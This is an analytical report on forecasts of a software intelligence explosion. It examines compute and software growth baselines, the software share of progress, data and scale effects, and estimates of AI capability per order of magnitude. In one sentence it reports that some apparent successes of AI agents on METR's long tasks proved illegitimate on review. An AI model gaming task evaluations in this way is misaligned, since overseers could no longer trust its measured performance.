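Epoch AI's estimates for individual models show that compute has grown unevenly. The yearly rates below are calculated from those estimates and the models' release dates.

| Model | Release | Training compute (calculations) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Over 50× since GPT-2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.5× since GPT-3 |
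| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 3.9× since GPT-4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.6× since GPT-4 |

Training compute grew unusually fast between GPT-2 and GPT-3 because language models had been small experiments, and companies could make them far larger with money and chips that already existed. A baseline that starts in 2018 or 2019 includes this catch-up growth. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, training compute grew about tenfold a year, twice the rate Epoch AI reports for the period since 2020. A threefold yearly gain from algorithms would bring the total to about 30-fold a year, close to Anthropic's figure, not counting any gains from post-training.

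MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate an even faster rate between GPT-2 and GPT-4. They put the growth in effective compute at a factor of 100,000 to a million, or closer to ten million with post-training included. A ten-million-fold gain over four years is 1.75 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, six orders of magnitude would equal only 3.4 years of progress.

Part of the growth in training compute since 2020 came from training models for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Without this, compute would have grown about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Companies can't keep lengthening their runs for long, because a company that trains one model for a year has to do without the better chips and algorithms that appear in the meantime. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months and expects companies to reach it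 around 2027.

Greenblatt gets 3.5-fold annual growth in computation by multiplying growth in spending (2.6-fold a year) by growth in the computation a dollar buys (1.35-fold). This leaves out growth from longer training runs. He thought runs might get shorter, because being stuck in a long one is a bigger disadvantage when algorithms improve faster. His baseline year is therefore closer to the year companies could expect from 2025 on than to an average year of 2020–2024.

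After GPT-4, the best-known models were no longer the ones trained with the most compute. In May 2025 Greenblatt saw few models in regular use that had taken much more compute than GPT-4. He thought companies were getting better returns from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. The table's figures for OpenAI fit his view, with training compute growing only about 1.6-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That estimate is very rough, because Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 runs from no growth to nearly tenfold growth over the whole period. Meanwhile, xAI kept close to the old trend with Grok 4. A forecaster who followed OpenAI's main models would therefore report a much slower recent baseline than one who followed the industry's largest runs.

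The supply of chips will also affect future baselines. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The computing power used in individual training runs can grow faster than this total for a while by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

### Evidence that progress has sped up since 2024

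Training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year, but there is good evidence that AI systems have been improving faster since 2024. Some of that evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace in the scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a new record and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet. The best fit put that point in April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

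To test how much this depended on which models were in the data, Epoch AI drew new samples from them and repeated the fit. The speed-up was usually between 1.3 and 3.1 times, and the date of the bend ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. In 80% to 90% of a similar set of samples, a bent line fit better than a single straight line, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. But Epoch AI didn't compare the bent line with a smooth curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

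Epoch AI's later report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), did test smooth curves. It fitted eight kinds of trend to early data on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted the following months. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the capabilities index, a collection of mathematics tests, and the length of the software tasks AI can complete. The best description used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for earlier models. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

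The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The difference may also be real, because the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works especially well. Skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

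Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the record rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The old pace of 6 points is lower than the 8.3 in the first analysis because that analysis covered every record-setter from late 2021 to April 2024, while this one covers models without reasoning from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Progress has become 1.9 or 2.3 times as fast, depending on which models are used to measure the old pace.

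The evidence on software tasks comes from METR, a research group that tests AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system completes half the time. In its first results, from early 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) then enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. The new estimates depend heavily on the starting year:

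| Start of period | Doubling time | Growth in time horizon a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

Doublings since 2024 have been about 2.2 times as fast as the average since 2019, which is similar to the change in Epoch AI's index. The new tasks account for some of this speedup. With the old tasks, the doubling times were 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Switching to the new ones lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

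Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 in METR's data as of October 2026, so the faster trend has continued. It adds that METR lists some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, without a time horizon. It also reports that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours proved illegitimate on review, which makes recent models look better than they are.

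Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat the growth rates of compute and the time horizon as constant from 2019 to 2025. In their model, this means the two rates move together, so halving growth in compute would halve growth in the horizon. If the horizon has been growing much faster since 2024 while growth in compute has stayed the same, the model misses something about recent years. But METR's estimate of growth since 2024 covers a short period, and a few strong AI models can change it considerably.

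None of these results directly measures growth in effective compute. If each OOM of effective compute still raised the index by as many points as before, a doubled pace would mean that effective compute was growing by two OOMs a year instead of one, or a hundredfold. Training compute supplies a factor of five, so software would have to supply the other factor of 20. But developers may have found methods that raise scores mainly in programming and mathematics, in which case effective compute for other tasks has grown more slowly. The evidence strongly suggests that AI has progressed faster in programming and mathematics recently than it did before 2024, but it doesn't give a new baseline in OOMs per year.

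### Frozen and rolling baselines

Because the pace of AI progress can change, a forecaster has to choose between a frozen and a rolling baseline. A frozen baseline always uses the same past years, as Forethought does with 2020–2024. A rolling baseline uses the most recent pace, so the amount of progress that counts as a year changes over time.

Suppose effective compute used to grow by one order of magnitude (OOM) a year and now grows by two. If a forecaster with a rolling baseline predicts "three years of AI progress in one year", they mean six OOMs. On a frozen baseline of one OOM a year, the same prediction is six years of progress in one. The difference is slightly larger on Epoch AI's index, where three years at the pace of reasoning models add 42 points, which would have taken seven years at the pace of earlier models.

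A rolling baseline, such as the previous year's pace, can hide an explosion while it is happening. If the pace of progress doubled every year, a forecaster using that baseline would report two years of progress in one every time. Measured against the starting pace, the successive years would bring 2, 4, 8 and 16 years of progress.

A frozen baseline keeps forecasts from different dates comparable, but it gradually stops matching what people think of as a normal year. If the pace has already doubled, then "three years of progress in one" on the old baseline requires AI to advance only 1.5 times as fast as it does now. Readers who picture the last three years will imagine twice as much progress as the forecaster means.

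The rate set by a rolling baseline can also fall. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that can complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033, four years later than if the trend in compute had continued. After such a slowdown, an ordinary year would bring less progress, so an explosion of six OOMs would equal more years of progress than it does today.

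### Counting AI's help twice

The recent pace is especially misleading if AI has already been speeding up research. Greenblatt forecasts five years of progress, or about six orders of magnitude, where a year of progress means what research would achieve in a year without AI's help.

In his example, AI help already triples the pace of progress in the year before full automation, so that year produces roughly 3.5 OOMs. A forecaster who mistook it for a normal year and multiplied its progress by five would predict more than 17 OOMs, which is beyond the most distant limits in Forethought's range.

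Greenblatt corrects for this by counting that calendar year as three years of progress, which brings the total back to about six OOMs. Measuring against the recent, already accelerated pace makes the correction unnecessary, but he warns that this requires a good understanding of how much AI had been helping.

The correction affects forecasts of when an explosion will come as well as how large it will be. If full automation arrives soon, AI will probably have improved unusually fast in the years just before it. Extending that accelerated pace gives a faster explosion, which is one reason Greenblatt expects progress after automation to be faster if automation comes early.

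The unassisted baseline should exclude only the part of a speed-up that AI caused. Epoch AI links the acceleration of 2024 to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. If human researchers would have developed those methods just as quickly without AI, the baseline should include the faster pace. In the earlier example, the pace doubled from one OOM a year to two. If people caused the doubling, an unassisted year is now worth two OOMs, so a gain of six OOMs is three years of progress. If AI caused all of it, an unassisted year is still worth one OOM, so the same gain is six years of progress.

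## How does the split between hardware and software change the count?

Because hardware stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion, the number of years of AI progress it produces depends on how much of an ordinary year's progress comes from software. Forethought assumes that software contributes half. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with a share from about 30% to 70%, and recent experiments suggest that part of software's contribution would disappear if hardware stopped growing.

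### The share formula

Suppose effective compute grows by B orders of magnitude (OOMs) in a baseline year, and software supplies a fraction s of that growth. Software then contributes s × B OOMs and hardware contributes (1 − s) × B. If automated researchers make software progress f times as fast while the company's compute stays fixed, a calendar year brings f × s × B OOMs. Dividing by B converts this into years of AI progress:

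**years of AI progress in one calendar year, compute fixed = f × s**

If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, the hardware part of an ordinary year comes on top:

**years of AI progress in one calendar year, compute growing = f × s + (1 − s)**

The size of the baseline cancels out. The speed-up f is an average over the whole year. Forethought's middle value for the initial speed-up is eight, and if software progress stayed at that pace, the share would change the result as follows:

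| Software share | Years of AI progress, compute fixed | Years of AI progress, compute growing | Speed-up needed for three years in one, compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.8 | 3.45 | 8.6 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.50 | 6.0 |
| 65% | 5.2 | 5.55 | 4.6 |

If software's share of progress is 35%, an eightfold speed-up produces just under three years of progress in one year, while at 65% a speed-up of less than five is enough to reach three. Growing compute adds less than a year in every row, because the formula assumes that faster software research doesn't make chips arrive sooner. The formula also leaves out the indirect effect of compute on f, which rises when more chips let researchers run more experiments.

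### Software years and AI years

Multiplying years of software progress by s, the share of AI progress that comes from software, gives years of AI progress. Forgetting this step is the most common mistake in reading these forecasts. Aschenbrenner forecasts a decade of algorithmic progress, which is only about five years of AI progress, so the mistake makes his forecast look twice as large. With a software share of 35%, it would make a forecast look nearly three times as large.

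A higher estimate of past software progress can make a software intelligence explosion look faster but smaller when measured in years of AI progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year, and the estimate of yearly growth in software efficiency is revised from threefold to tenfold, software's share of AI progress rises from 41% to 59%. An eightfold speed-up in software progress then brings 4.7 years of AI progress in one year instead of 3.2. But a baseline year of AI progress also grows, from 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) to 1.7. If software can improve by ten OOMs before it reaches its limits, that improvement now equals 5.9 years of AI progress instead of 8.5.

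### How researchers estimate the share

The share is a ratio of logarithms:

**s = log(software growth) ÷ [log(software growth) + log(compute growth)]**

Compute growth is reasonably well established, at fivefold a year by Epoch AI's figure. Researchers can't observe software growth directly, so they infer it by comparing models, and their estimates depend on the method of comparison.

One approach is to hold performance fixed, find the models that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and measure how fast the compute required fell. Usually only a few models are suitable, so the results are erratic. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that, taken literally, this is a fivefold gain in a month, which compounds to 244-million-fold in a year.

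Fixed-performance comparisons also include gains from catching up. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability and used 3% of the training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the larger one. A company trying to surpass its best model therefore can't count on progress at the catch-up rate.

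Price trends exaggerate software progress for similar reasons. The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Tadepalli attributes much of this fall to cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and methods that use more compute in training to save compute when the model runs. Adjusted for hardware, the software part is close to the rate for pre-training.

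Researchers can instead hold compute fixed and measure how much better the newer model is. They then convert the improvement into the extra compute the older method would have needed, which they call a compute-equivalent gain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this comparison that software growth is two- to fivefold a year. This method is closer to the conditions of a software intelligence explosion, in which a company with fixed hardware also needs a better model from the same compute. However, few pairs of models are so closely matched in training compute.

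The third approach, Shapley attribution, uses a method from game theory to divide a joint result among its causes. Suppose a company adopts a new algorithm and also uses 100 times as much compute. The algorithm gives a 2-fold gain at the old amount of compute and a 20-fold gain at the new one, so the total gain is 2,000-fold, or 3.3 OOMs. The algorithm gets credit for 0.3 OOMs if it comes first and 1.3 if the compute comes first. The Shapley method averages the two and credits the algorithm with 0.8 OOMs, about a quarter of the total. That is a fair way to describe the past, but a company that never got the extra compute would have gained only 0.3 OOMs.

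### Why estimates in 2025 ran from 5% to 55%

In May 2025, Eli Lifland collected the available estimates of the software share and added his own:

| Estimate | Software share | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley attribution in Epoch AI's 2024 study | 5–40% | Covers pre-training only |
| Epoch AI's website | 35% | Assumes slower growth in compute |
| Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study, informally | About 50% | Adds improvements made after pre-training |
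| Lifland | 55% | Adds algorithms that help more at larger scale |

The lowest estimates of software's share are for the years after 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The Shapley method put the share at only 5–15% for that period. Ho didn't consider the drop reliable. He also thought the study's test, predicting text, was a poor guide to how useful a model is.

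Lifland began with software growth of about fourfold a year, which would make software's share 48%, close to Ho's figure. He raised it to 55% to account for algorithms that help more at larger scale, but he was very unsure how large this adjustment should be.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The 2024 study's central estimate, that pre-training efficiency triples each year, is still widely used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it in its calculations. The paper also reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

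Other recent estimates are higher, mostly because they measure performance on tests of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models on a common scale of capability. Its main method gives software growth of sixfold a year, and a direct comparison of models at fixed capability gives a central figure of tenfold, with individual results from 2- to 400-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index of test scores. Its sixtyfold figure is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that earlier models had already reached.

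*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) points to three similar estimates. Epoch AI's older estimate is that the compute required halves every eight months. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that progress was about fourfold a year. A study of prices for openly available models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, found about threefold. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the three figures come from pre-training results, an executive's judgement and the cost of running finished models.

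In February 2026, Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and settled on tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He includes post-training, which most of the underlying data capture poorly. The table converts these estimates into shares, using fivefold annual growth in compute, and applies an eightfold speed-up with compute fixed:

| Estimate | Software growth a year | Software share | Years of AI progress in one year |
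|---|---|---|---|
| Three agreeing estimates | 3–4× | 41–46% | 3.2–3.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 53% | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 59% | 4.7 |
| Epoch AI, 80% interval | 2–50× | 30–71% | 2.4–5.7 |
| MIRI, catch-up rate | 60× | 72% | 5.7 |

Software growth of 60-fold a year is twenty times as large as threefold growth, but it gives less than twice as many years, because software's share of progress depends on the logarithms of the growth rates. Forethought's 50% share is well within the range.

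Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found a much lower share for software in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated how scores on a difficult multiple-choice test depended on training compute, release date and developer. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Between the top model of the first period and the top model of the last, compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while software advances shared across the industry multiplied effective compute by only 7.5. On a logarithmic scale, shared software progress made up less than a fifth of the two gains combined.

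This comparison exaggerates the role of hardware. From Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, compute grew 5,000-fold in less than two years, far faster than the industry's trend. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so a 7.5-fold gain from software is roughly 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, software's share of progress is 44%. Even this is probably too low, because Mertens and colleagues exclude techniques particular to one developer from the 7.5-fold gain, although these are also software.

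### How much of the software gain is data?

In these forecasts, software includes training data. If much of the past software gain came from better data, software's share of progress stays the same, but it is less obvious that automated researchers could speed up all of the software progress.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience in the field that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Qwen3, released in 2025, has almost the same architecture as Llama 2, released in 2023, but performs far better. Millidge credits Qwen3's training data, which includes large amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and questions resembling the tests. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Millidge offered no measurements but proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see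 which change matters more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model design and a public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations from scratch, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. With about 10^19 calculations of training compute, the newest data were worth a 12-fold increase in compute and the newest design a 3.7-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two-thirds of the gain.

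The experiment's models used millions of times less compute than leading ones, and the result may not hold at larger scales. A small model benefits from carefully chosen text because it can't absorb much. A large model can also learn from poorer text, and may do worse if developers filter so heavily that they have to repeat the same text many times. Larger models could also benefit more from new designs, some of which exist mainly to keep big training runs stable. The combined gain in the experiment was only 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual estimate for pre-training.

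Suppose automated researchers could speed up work on algorithms eightfold but work on data only twofold. If data supplied two-thirds of software progress, software overall would advance four times as fast (8 × ⅓ + 2 × ⅔). At a software share of 50%, a year would then bring two years of AI progress instead of four.

Greenblatt doubts that data work would lag behind in this way. He pointed out to Patel and Han that many past improvements came from testing which collections of text produced better models. Automated researchers could do much of that testing. However, most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from choosing more carefully within a fixed archive are limited.

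Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that much of the measured software progress may have come from data and that further gains may be harder. Developers have so far improved data mainly by drawing on what people already know, for example by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI surpasses the experts, it has to create better examples itself, which it can do by thinking for longer or by practising on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

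Data problems would make each step slower, perhaps by half, but Forethought expects the slowdown to be about the same at every stage. If each step would otherwise have taken less time than the one before, it still would. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. A delay of that size still matters for forecasts about a single year, because at a steady pace it would reduce four years of progress in one year to two.

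### Innovations that need scale

The share formula treats hardware and software as separate factors, so in the formula a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same amount whether the training run is small or large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that for the most important algorithms, the multiplier varies with the size of the training run.

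Researchers tried to explain a 2024 study's estimate that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer itself, made training 7.9 times more efficient at this small scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

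The missing gains appeared when they made the models larger. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. At a modest level of performance the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two trends to the training runs of 2023 gives the following gains:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
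| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× |
| All changes together | About 3,360× |

The two largest changes account for 88% of the total on a log scale, and both bring larger gains as compute grows. Researchers invented the Transformer in 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept increasing because companies kept building larger models. Older studies counted that increase as a steady flow of new software.

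The rate of software progress therefore depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. They assume this design is twice as efficient as a standard Transformer, however large the training run. But its advantage over an LSTM rises by 63% a year as training runs grow.

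The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the LSTM trend has to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute to reach 2023. A small error in its slope would change the 352-fold figure a great deal, although the two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25%. The researchers didn't test data or post-training.

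Some of the simplifications probably understate the effect. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, reaching 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other. It also describes reinforcement learning as likely to work better at scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce its successes. There is no clean measurement of this.

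### What is left when hardware stops growing

Forethought used figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper to compare algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute. With the actual growth in compute, algorithms became about 21,400 times more efficient, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 calculations, algorithms would have become 155 times more efficient, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the Transformer. So roughly half of the progress, counted in doublings, needed growing compute.

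The share formula can include this effect. Let u be the fraction of past software progress that came from existing algorithms working better as compute grew. Automated research can't speed that part up. It stops when compute is fixed and continues at its ordinary pace when compute grows at trend:

| | Compute fixed | Compute growing |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | f × s × (1 − u) | f × s × (1 − u) + s × u + (1 − s) |
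| f = 8, s = 0.5, u = 0 | 4.0 years | 4.5 years |
| f = 8, s = 0.5, u = 0.5 | 2.0 years | 2.75 years |

With an eightfold speed-up, one year then brings two years of AI progress instead of four. The correction applies only if f describes how much faster researchers find new algorithms. An estimate of how much faster AI would progress at a company with frozen hardware may already include it.

Holding hardware constant could also determine whether progress accelerates. Forethought's 2026 article on data bottlenecks says that if algorithmic progress would be half as fast with constant training compute, its estimate of r, the returns to software research, should be halved. Halving the middle value of 1.2 gives 0.6, and progress would slow down after the initial speed-up. Forethought acknowledges that this could very plausibly block an explosion. However, halving 1.2 may be too large a correction.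 Forethought's original calculation had already lowered r from 3 to 1.7 because researchers would have no new, larger scales of hardware to explore, and the two corrections seem to overlap.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which fixed compute eventually stops progress. In their example, capability equals training compute multiplied by either the quality of the algorithms or the amount of compute, whichever is smaller. With 1,000 units of compute, raising the quality of algorithms from 10 to 1,000 improves capability a hundredfold, but raising it further to a million adds nothing. If compute then grew tenfold, capability would rise a hundredfold, because the cap on useful algorithm quality would also rise tenfold. A software explosion on fixed hardware could therefore look like a failure until compute grew.

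They don't think the historical pattern has to continue, though. Companies expected compute to grow, so they had more reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale than for others. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute would search for methods that make better use of it, as university groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. This reply is plausible, but there is little historical evidence of how many such methods exist. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, suspects they are hard to find, since otherwise someone would probably have found them already.

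Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. If so, u may be smaller for recent progress than for the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, though this isn't certain because the effect of better data may also depend on scale.

An explosion would also start with an enormous amount of compute. Freezing hardware would prevent further growth, but algorithms that work only in large training runs would still be available. Forethought suggests that each new scale may make a new set of algorithms worth using. If so, a company that stopped at 10^32 calculations could still have many improvements to find that were useless at 10^27. The historical record would then be a poor guide to the rate of progress, which could be higher or lower.

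Researchers would still have to identify those algorithms without testing every idea in a full-sized training run. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that this is difficult because the most valuable advances often look unimpressive in small models. In tests on a 165-million-parameter model, three techniques that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. Advances that depend on scale have brought gains of 10- to 50-fold or more.

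Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer companies can afford training runs at the largest scale. Josephson replied that even a small experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal an algorithm that depends on scale. That explains why progress has continued, but it also supports Davidson's case, because a company that stopped adding hardware would still have those chips.

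Such a company could still make its largest training runs bigger for a while. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. Putting all of that compute into one run would allow a tenfold increase, equal to about 17 months of growth at the usual rate, but the company would have to give up its experiments.

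## How much more capable is an AI after a year's worth of progress?

Forethought gives two examples of three years of AI progress, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT) and from GPT-3.5 to o3. GPT-2 could write a few paragraphs that stayed roughly on topic. GPT-3.5 could answer questions and write short programs, and o3 could solve competition problems in mathematics and programming that most people trained in those subjects cannot.

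Readers can picture these steps because they can compare all three models with people. But a software intelligence explosion begins when AI systems match top experts, and beyond that point readers have no human example of what three more years of progress would add.

The two historical steps also differ in size. GPT-3.5 used about a thousand times as much training compute as GPT-2, while GPT-4 used roughly ten times as much as GPT-3.5. The extra compute alone therefore accounts for three OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, or three years of progress at tenfold a year, before counting better algorithms.

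### Greenblatt's exchange rate

In June 2025, writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated the effect of each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute once AI has fully automated AI research. Better software lets a company run more copies of an AI, run them faster or make each copy more able. He chose one plausible mix, in which each OOM gives three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a gain in ability equal to a 20-fold rise in rank among human professionals, or about 1.2 standard deviations.

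A 20-fold rise in rank moves the 1,000th-best software engineer to 50th place. Greenblatt assumes that each such rise takes about the same amount of progress anywhere in the top quarter of a profession. For an AI already as good as the best engineer, he imagines 20 copies of the Earth, each with its own best engineer, and picks the best of the 20.

A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's abilities spread around the average. If abilities follow a bell curve, a person one SD above the average is better than 84% of people in the profession, and a person two SDs above is better than 98%.

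Greenblatt expects a mix because some work benefits more from many workers than from brilliant ones. Training runs also have to get shorter as progress speeds up, which favours smaller and faster models. And many discoveries cut costs without making a model smarter. He thinks a company that cared only about ability might get 1.3 or 1.4 SDs from each OOM, only slightly more than the mix provides.

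The value of a year of progress then depends on the baseline. The table applies Greenblatt's rates to three of the baselines compared earlier:

| Growth in effective compute in a baseline year | Copies | Speed | Rise in rank | Rise in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× (Forethought) | 3× | 1.25× | 20× | 1.2 |
| 15× (Greenblatt) | 3.6× | 1.3× | 34× | 1.4 |
| 35× (Anthropic) | 5.5× | 1.4× | 100× | 1.9 |

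### Six orders of magnitude, worked through

To estimate what his forecast of six OOMs would bring, Greenblatt starts with 20,000 AI copies, each about as good as the tenth-best AI researcher in the world and working at 50 times human speed. He gets the speed by multiplying four guesses: 3x for working around the clock, 5x for faster thinking, 2x for better coordination, and 2x for varying the computation used per step or handing work to a cheaper, faster model. The product is 60, which he rounds down to 50. Together, the copies would do the work of a million human researchers.

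| | At full automation | After six OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed, compared with a person | 50× | 200× |
| Total labour, in human researchers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Rank in AI research | 10th best | Best of 10 million Earths |
| Rank in other research fields | 100th best | Best of 1 million Earths |
| Ability in other research fields | 1 SD below the best person | About 6 SDs above the best person |

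Greenblatt rounds generously to get four billion workers. Multiplying his factors exactly gives 2.8 billion, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the factors themselves. He thinks there is about an even chance that such a workforce could, within a year, transform technology as much as extreme forms of atom-by-atom manufacturing would.

Forethought uses the same rates but a different starting point. Six OOMs, or six years of progress at its baseline, would turn 30,000 top experts thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million AI researchers thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would be about three times as far ahead of the top human expert as that expert is ahead of a median one.

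Forethought's 60% forecast is for at least three years of progress, which is only half as many OOMs. At Greenblatt's rates, three years would give about 800,000 copies at nearly 60 times human speed, each 3.6 SDs more capable than at the start. That would still be an enormous change, but much of it would come from having more and faster workers.

### Evidence for one standard deviation per OOM

The rise in ability is the hardest of these rates to estimate. Greenblatt puts it at perhaps a bit above one standard deviation per order of magnitude, with huge error bars.

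Some of his evidence comes from exams that many people take. He converted the percentile scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into SDs. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SDs on the SAT (for US college admissions), 1.2 on the LSAT (for law school admissions), and 1.9 on an advanced calculus exam. He estimated the overall gap at about one SD and the difference in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 OOMs, which gives 0.7 to 1 SD per OOM.

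This comparison uses one pair of models, and the gap between them varies almost fourfold across exams. On some tests GPT-4 scored close to full marks, which hides part of its lead. People taking a law-school exam are also a different population from professional researchers, so a standard deviation may represent a different amount of skill in each group.

Greenblatt also compared three OpenAI reasoning models: o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each successive model was about one SD better on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and on AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI reported that o3 took ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thought it plausible that o1 took about ten times as much as o1-preview. That would again give about one SD per OOM.

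Those tenfold increases are in reinforcement learning compute, not pre-training compute. If reinforcement learning was a small part of the total, then total compute grew by much less than tenfold, and each OOM of total compute improved performance by more than one SD. Greenblatt expects this error to be mild, because reinforcement learning drives most of the improvement in competitive programming. However, the same OOM may produce less improvement in work that is harder to grade than a contest problem.

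AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, suggests a higher rate. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt counts this as a gain of 1.9 standard deviations from a little under three times the compute, or about four standard deviations per order of magnitude of compute.

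Greenblatt read these numbers off a graph of a single training run. Comparing two moments in one run can make progress look too fast, because the model may be too small to make good use of further training and developers usually shrink the learning steps near the end. The final version of AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and apparently needed more compute to reach the same levels. The program also searches through possible moves while it plays, and Greenblatt thinks the rate might be close to one SD per OOM without that search. His overall range from AlphaGo Zero is two to four SD per OOM.

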